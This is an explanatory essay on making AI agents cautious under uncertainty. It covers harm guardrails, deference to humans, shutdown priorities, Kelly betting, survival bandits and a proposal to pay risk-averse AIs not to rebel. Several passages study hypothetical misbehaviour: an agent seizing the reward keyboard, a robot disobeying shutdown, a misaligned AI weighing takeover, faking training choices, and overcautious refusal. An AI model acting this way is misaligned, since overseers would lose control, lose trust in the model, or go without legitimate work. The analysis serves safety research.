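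Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a ten-armed bandit that explodes and ends the run if a reward is too high. This imitates a business whose most profitable actions are also its most dangerous. The average reward from each arm depends on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 theories. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps with each guardrail.

The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising α close to 1 let most actions through, and explosions became frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average probability of harm across theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5 per cent, the proof requires α to be below about 0.00005, where the agent does almost nothing.

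A second test compared the estimates with the true probabilities. With a large α, the estimates were too high much more often than the proof guarantees. The guardrail overestimated the danger of fairly safe actions, but for very dangerous ones, with a true harm probability of one half, its estimates were usually too low.

Even a perfect estimate of harm doesn't make a guardrail safe over a long run. Many explosions still occurred with a guardrail that used the true theory and allowed any action with up to a 10 per cent chance of harm. If every action carried that chance, an agent would have a 93 per cent chance of an explosion within 25 steps. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent would require a limit of about 0.04 per cent per step.

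Both proposals might also stop an agent from tampering with its own measurements. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward. One model predicts that the reward equals the number typed, and another that it reflects the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. Cohen and Hutter argue that an agent keeping both models would assign this plan the low value predicted by the second, though they call the argument informal and unsettled. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about models of harm and models of recorded harm. The evidence supports both equally well until the recording fails, so a cautious enough set of models includes both.

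### When asking is worthwhile

The mentor in these designs is a source of safe behaviour. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, instead consider a person the agent is trying to help, who knows better than the agent what she wants. They build on a game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or let the person decide.

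Suppose the proposal is worth 10 if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot assigns probability q to her wanting it, and she makes the wrong choice with probability e.

| Robot's choice | Expected value | With q = 0.6 and e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the proposal | 20q − 10 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | 10(q − e) | 5 |

With these payoffs, letting her decide is best whenever she is less likely to make a mistake than the robot acting on its own best guess. At q = 0.6, that means e must be below 0.4. If the robot is certain that she wants the proposal, it gains nothing by asking, and asking lowers its expected payoff if she ever makes mistakes.

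Benavoli and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. If the person never errs, an uncertain robot always does best by deferring. If she sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers, even when it is wrong. If asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a person who never errs. They checked this in 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. A version that calculated only a single best estimate never deferred, but three versions that also represented their uncertainty did.

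The robot's uncertainty here is an ordinary probability. Benavoli and colleagues argue, against critics who would prefer sets of probabilities, that precise Bayesian learning can still represent a person's imprecise preferences. But a set can change the robot's decision. If the robot knows only that q is between 0.3 and 0.9, carrying out the proposal has a lowest expected value of −4, and letting her decide has a lowest expected value of 10(0.3 − e). Under MMEU, the robot then asks if e is below 0.3 and otherwise does nothing. If it also knows only that e is between 0 and 0.5, the lowest expected value of asking is −2, so it does nothing. Knightian uncertainty is therefore a good reason to ask when it is about the proposal, but a reason not to ask when it is about the adviser.

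The person may also be unable to rank two options, perhaps because one is faster and the other is safer. Designers who train language models on human comparisons usually make people choose anyway. Benavoli and colleagues show that such a person may choose differently on different occasions, so a robot may mistake this for error and stop deferring to her. They recommend letting people answer that they can't compare the options. If she can give that answer and doesn't err, deferring is never worse than acting alone by every one of her standards, though the robot may find that none of its options is clearly best.

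### Harms that no gain can offset

Benavoli and colleagues drop the kind of continuity requirement that makes an MMEU agent accept small chances of ruin. They use lexicographic utilities, which rank options by the most important consideration and use the next one only to break ties. "Non-Archimedean" in their title means that no amount of the less important good can add up to the more important one.

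Suppose a robot is instructed to shut down. It gets a bonus of 25 for obeying, and each task it could finish by disobeying is worth 10. It obeys if two tasks remain and disobeys if three do. Any finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks, but a lexicographic priority, which ranks obeying above any number of tasks, does not. The robot's preference about shutting down must also depend on whether it has been instructed to. If it always valued shutting down, it would try to cause its own shutdown, and if it always valued staying on, it would try to prevent shutdown.

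The same priority is much harder to apply to harms that an agent can make less likely but can't rule out. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some chance of a fatal accident. Similarly, if cooling the vessel lowered the chance of a burst from 10 in a billion to 9 in a billion, the reactor program would have to cool it, whatever that did to output. Output would matter only when choosing between settings with exactly the same chance of a burst. The priority is easier to apply to shutdown instructions because the robot can obey them for certain.

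### Too cautious to act

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever used a certain catalyst, there is a possible version of the world in which using it ends all reward, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't try it until the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter mention Chris Gaskett's 2003 finding that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good in practice.

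They reply that their agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and can do better. In their example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually takes the better action more than half the time. They also argue informally that people often overlook patterns that their observations make 99 per cent certain, and that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could use these patterns. This is plausible for a β of 0.99, but the safety bound may require a β so close to 1 that the agent could use few of them.

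Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories will always fit the data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest adding a mentor to show which actions are safe.

### Mentors who make mistakes

The safety theorem does not cover anything the mentor does. If an operator disables an alarm and nothing goes wrong, the event now has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. The agent becomes less likely to ask over time, which gives the mentor fewer chances to make mistakes, but it asks most often early on, when it knows least.

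A mentor may also take over too late. The theorem allows the agent to reach a situation where every action would burst the vessel, and only then hand over the controls. The theorem would cover reaching that situation as an unprecedented event only if the agent's models could detect it within their limits, and detecting that a burst has become unavoidable may take far more computation than detecting a burst. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge a related weakness in systems that rely on a mentor to intervene, because the mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that he would never have begun himself.

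### When waiting is dangerous

In Cohen and Hutter's model, the mentor answers at once, so asking never causes a delay. In the exploding bandit, the episode ends if the guardrail rejects every action. Neither assumption fits a reactor whose pressure is already rising, because the pressure can keep rising while the agent waits for an answer or after it stops acting.

Suppose the program can open a relief valve that nobody has used before. Its most cautious plausible theory puts the chance of a burst at 30 per cent if the program opens the valve and 40 per cent if it waits for the operator. A guardrail that rejects any action with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm forbids opening the valve, which leaves the vessel in greater danger. To avoid this, the guardrail must treat waiting as another action and compare the two. Cohen and Hutter's agent does this, because its models predict the outcome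 of every policy, including doing nothing.

Designers can also make stopping safer. Benavoli and colleagues say that people can safely switch off an aircraft's autopilot because a qualified pilot is there to take over. They say that when no one is available to take over, the system needs a fail-safe condition that it can enter by itself.

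## Bankruptcy and all-or-nothing gambles: caution when the odds are known

The reactor program was cautious because the effects of running hotter were unknown. But bets can also ruin an agent when the odds are known exactly. The set of priors then contains only one, so it adds no caution. The agent's caution has to come from how it values gains and losses, or from what happens when its money runs out.

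### Repeated bets

Suppose a trading program starts with $100 and bets all its money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases the money by 50 per cent and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. On average, one toss multiplies the money by 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent. But one head and one tail multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 per cent per toss.

After 100 tosses, the average result is about $13,150 and the median is 52 cents. A few lucky runs account for most of the average, and only about 14 runs in 100 finish with more than $100. An MMEU agent with linear utility would still stake everything on every toss, because each toss has a positive expected gain under its single prior. If the broker permanently closes any account that falls below $1, most runs played this way end in ruin.

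John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, proposed a different rule in 1956. The bettor stakes the fraction f of its money that makes the average growth rate as high as possible. For this coin, the growth rate per toss is

0.5 · log(1 + 0.5f) + 0.5 · log(1 − 0.4f)

which is highest when f is 1/4. The median result after 100 tosses is then about $186. If the program stakes more than half its money each time, the median shrinks, even though the average keeps growing.

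Paul Samuelson and other expected utility theorists replied that Kelly's rule is right only for people whose utility is the logarithm of their money. Someone with linear utility should stake everything, because over 100 tosses that gives an average of $13,150, compared with about $346 under Kelly's rule. Someone whose utility is −1/w, where w is wealth, should stake about an eighth of their money, which is less than Kelly's rule recommends. The median outcome doesn't determine how much a bettor should care about the rare enormous win. This reply is correct, but Kelly's rule is still a reasonable choice for an agent that must avoid going broke and has little use for a fortune.

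A Kelly bettor never risks everything, because it maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It therefore violates the continuity axiom that makes an MMEU agent accept some small chance of ruin. The drawback is that it would refuse a bet with a one in a billion chance of losing its last dollar, however large the prize.

### A budget that can run out

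Kelly's bettor is cautious because its utility function is curved. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent that simply adds up its rewards can also become cautious, or reckless, if its budget can run out. The paper uses a survival bandit, in which each reward or loss changes the budget and the agent must stop when the budget reaches zero. The agent knows the odds of every action.

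The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction reaches zero, the user leaves. Suppose satisfaction is 10 and one round remains.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward if the loss stops at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

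The assistant gives the very detailed answer. It can lose only the 10 it has, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability, like that of a company's shareholders.

Survival matters more when many rounds remain. If 200 rounds are left, they are worth well over 1,000 to an assistant that keeps the user. It should therefore ask for more detail about eleven times, giving up 6 each time, until one bad moderate answer can no longer end the conversation. The total given up is about 66, which is less than the expected loss from a 10 per cent chance of losing everything that follows.

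Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results:

- With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The budget it needs for this falls as the end approaches, because fewer losses can still occur.
- With a small budget, it chooses the action most likely to survive the next round if that action's advantage in survival is at least (r + v₁ − v₀)/v₁. Here r is the immediate reward it gives up, and v₁ and v₀ are the highest and lowest values that the remaining rounds can have. If these are 7, 1,000 and 950, an advantage of 5.7 percentage points is enough. A similar result covers survival to the end.
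- With a small budget and little time left, it chooses the action with the best possible gains, weighted by their probability, and ignores how large the losses are.

They also computed the best policies for several examples, including one with ten randomly generated actions. Among agents with small budgets, those with long horizons gave up a lot of reward to stay safe, while those with short horizons took risks.

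In one example, an agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each of three rounds. The silver coin always pays $1, and the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal chances. If the agent starts with the golden coin and plays as well as possible afterwards, it ends with $6.88 on average, against $6.50 if it starts with the silver one. The plan with the higher average leaves it bankrupt 62.5 per cent of the time.

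Now suppose the agent plays for a client who has to pay any debts. When the agent loses $10 with $1 in hand, it stops at zero and the client owes $9. Under the agent's plan, the client ends with $1.25 on average. Choosing the silver coin three times would have given the client $4 for certain.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models. Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, started with the golden coin when there was no limit on their thinking, but with the silver coin when told to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash started with silver regardless. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. The researchers offer these results as an illustration rather than statistical evidence, and the prompt told the models to maximise expected returns. Still, the results suggest that better reasoning can make an agent more willing to risk bankruptcy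 if its own losses stop there.

Increasing the penalty for a disaster has no effect in this model, because the agent already ignores any loss beyond its budget. The client can instead reward outcomes that occur only under a safe action. For the assistant, a large bonus for a neutral user reaction would work, because the user reacts neutrally only when the assistant asks for more detail. If the assistant's only options were moderate and very detailed answers, both of which can satisfy the user, no such bonus would be certain to work.

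Designers usually write the agent's objective themselves, so they can address this problem by counting the whole final loss or lengthening the horizon. In one of the computed examples, the agent stopped taking the risky action once the horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

### Paying an agent not to gamble

Jarne Ornia and colleagues treat shifts in risk attitude as a problem to correct, but the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want developers to create one on purpose. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they consider a misaligned AI that has goals its developers did not intend and could try to seize control of the world's resources. They propose paying AIs for their work, so that a misaligned one has something to lose, and training them to value extra money less the more they have.

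The utility function they use as an example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. No money has a utility of 0, $100 has 0.63, $394 has 0.98, and no fortune reaches 1. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because adding the same sum to every outcome never changes the agent's choice.

Suppose rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning vast resources and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. Its expected utility is almost exactly 0.5. If the AI cooperates, its developers promise it x dollars, but it believes that there is only a 51 per cent chance that they will pay. It prefers to cooperate if

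0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

Rearranging gives e^(−0.01x) < 0.01/0.51 = 1/51, so x must be above 100 · ln 51, or about $393.20, and an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, $394 is worth about as much as an income of 10 cents a day. An AI with linear utility would require almost all the resources it might otherwise seize.

The price depends on how much more likely payment is than a successful rebellion.

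| Chance of payment | Smallest offer that works, in whole dollars |
|---|---|
| 90% | $82 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% or less | None |

Kelly's logarithmic utility would not have the same effect, because it has no upper limit. Suppose an AI with logarithmic utility has $1,000, which it keeps even if it fails, and a 50% chance of gaining a quadrillion dollars. Buying off that AI would take about $1 billion, and a larger prize would raise the price.

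With the utility function above, how much risk of ruin an AI accepts depends on what it already has, so the payments matter as well as the risk aversion. An AI with $1,000 would refuse any gamble with more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of leaving it with nothing, whatever the prize, while one with $100 would accept up to a 37 per cent chance if the prize were large enough.

Making the AI even more risk-averse is not always safer. Suppose it could steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success, or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, it cooperates, but with one above about 0.07, it steals. Forethought also gives the example of a less risk-averse AI, with a coefficient 10,000 times smaller than 0.01. That AI is nearly neutral about gambles of $1,000, and it takes about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, to keep it from rebelling. The payment could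 still be worthwhile if the AI's work were valuable enough.

### Limits of the proposal

The scheme fails for an AI that is more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, and hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems that could then help to align later ones. A reader objected that such deals would prevent the failed rebellions that serve as warnings, and leave only those that nobody can stop. The reply on Forethought's newsletter was that an AI could provide similar evidence, without the damage, by revealing its misalignment in exchange for payment.

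A larger problem is that training on small gambles might not affect an AI's behaviour when the world is at stake. Developers could train it with prizes below $1,000 and test it with prizes up to $100,000, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over. Thornley and MacAskill report that in early experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. They argue that risk-averse choices are at least easy to reward correctly, since the trainer can calculate which gamble the utility function favours. The AI might also fake the desired choices to pass its training.

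Some critics doubt that a capable AI would keep preferences so odd that it would choose a 51 per cent chance of $394 over a 50 per cent chance of the universe. Forethought answers that these preferences are consistent with expected utility theory, so the usual arguments that an agent can be led into a sure loss don't apply. Repeating the gambles doesn't undermine the preferences either, because a 1963 result of Samuelson's implies that an agent of this kind that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects the whole series. This shows that the preferences are coherent, but not that an AI would never change them.

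The utility function also makes the agent extremely averse to large losses, because it flattens for gains but falls ever more steeply for losses. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up a near certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with the same kind of utility function that cared only about human welfare might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny added risk of a terrible future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates.

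They reply that payment gives the AI a way to soften a catastrophe, which it values almost as much as preventing one. If it expects to receive and spend its payment in 90 per cent of the cases where a catastrophe happens, it will follow instructions that raise the risk about tenfold. To accept a thousandfold increase, it would need to be more than 99.9 per cent confident of receiving and spending the payment in those cases. When the original risk is tiny, some useful instructions could raise it by more than that. They therefore advise developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the single goal of maximising welfare.

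### The same choice under MMEU

MMEU gives a different kind of protection. Suppose the AI has linear utility and knows only that its chance of a successful rebellion is between 0.3 and 0.7. If it succeeds, it seizes resources worth W dollars. The developers offer it $394.

| Utility | Chance of success | Chance of payment | Rebel, worst case | Cooperate, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
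| Linear | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.3W | 201 | Rebel |
| Linear | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1 | 0.3W | 0 | Rebel |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Cooperate |
| 1 − e^(−0.01w) | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Rebel |

With linear utility, ambiguity aversion lowers the value of rebelling from perhaps 0.5W to 0.3W, which makes no practical difference when W is vast. Even a worst-case chance of success of 1 in 1,000 would make rebelling worth far more than any wage. The AI would cooperate for a small sum only if it thought success might be almost impossible. If it thought success and payment might both be impossible, rebelling and cooperating would both be worth nothing in the worst case, and MMEU would produce another tie.

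If the AI also has the curved utility function, ambiguity about whether a rebellion would succeed makes it cheaper to pay off. An offer of $89 is enough when the worst-case chance of success is 0.3, compared with $394 when the chance is known to be 0.5. Ambiguity about payment has the opposite effect, and no offer works once the lowest chance of payment is 0.3 or less. A developer who wants a cautious AI to cooperate must therefore make its promise of payment as clear as possible. The curve in the utility function limits how much a huge prize can tempt the AI, while the set of priors penalises whichever option has the less certain odds. Neither makes the AI care about the people it would harm, so it still treats a successful rebellion as a prize even if it could ruin them.

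### Whose attitude to risk

So far the designer has chosen how cautious the agent is, but an agent acting for someone could instead adopt that person's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, begins with two people who like the same popular restaurant equally and agree that they have a 50 per cent chance of a table. One is willing to try for a table, while the other books somewhere duller. An AI assistant that knew their tastes and the odds, but not their attitudes to risk, couldn't choose correctly for both.

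"Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems" describes two kinds of agent. A proxy agent represents its user, for instance by answering her email, so it should take the risks that she would take. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, so its developers can set its risk attitude and publish its track record, as investment firms do when they offer a few standard portfolios. In one such set, the conservative portfolio returned 8.1 per cent a year with a maximum loss of 14 per cent, and the aggressive one returned 10 per cent with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent.

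Which kind is appropriate depends partly on why people dislike risk. If an adviser secretly gambles a client's savings and wins, she has lost nothing if she was cautious only to secure a comfortable retirement, but she has lost something if she cared about not being exposed to the gamble. Clatterbuck and colleagues also list arrangements between full deference to the user and full control by the developer. For example, a car could follow its owner's preferences within limits, but refuse to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit even if he likes to.

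The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that an agent acting for several people, or for someone whose attitude to risk it doesn't know, should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. This resembles a worst-case rule, except that it ranges over attitudes to risk instead of probabilities and excludes the extreme ones. It would be a sensible default for decisions that could ruin a client, but too cautious for minor ones such as booking restaurants.

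The survival bandit complicates deference to a client's attitude to risk. A trading agent might match its client's caution while her account is well funded, then start to gamble when the account is nearly empty and the contract is about to end. Developers who want a faithful proxy also need to test it under those conditions.

Developers also influence risk attitudes without choosing them. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave behavioural tasks to 50 language models and found that their attitudes to risk differed but were stable. Training the models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them significantly more risk-averse. A company that sets no policy on risk may therefore release a cautious agent without having decided how cautious it should be.

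Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) and Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026). According to Forethought, both companies roughly aim for their models to follow instructions within constraints. Unlike a worst-case rule, a constraint rules out certain acts, much as a lexicographic priority does, and leaves the agent to choose among the rest on other grounds. Thornley and MacAskill recommend that companies add risk aversion to these documents and measure how well their models comply. Even with that addition, the documents would prescribe a curved utility function, and the AI would still act on its best estimate of the odds.
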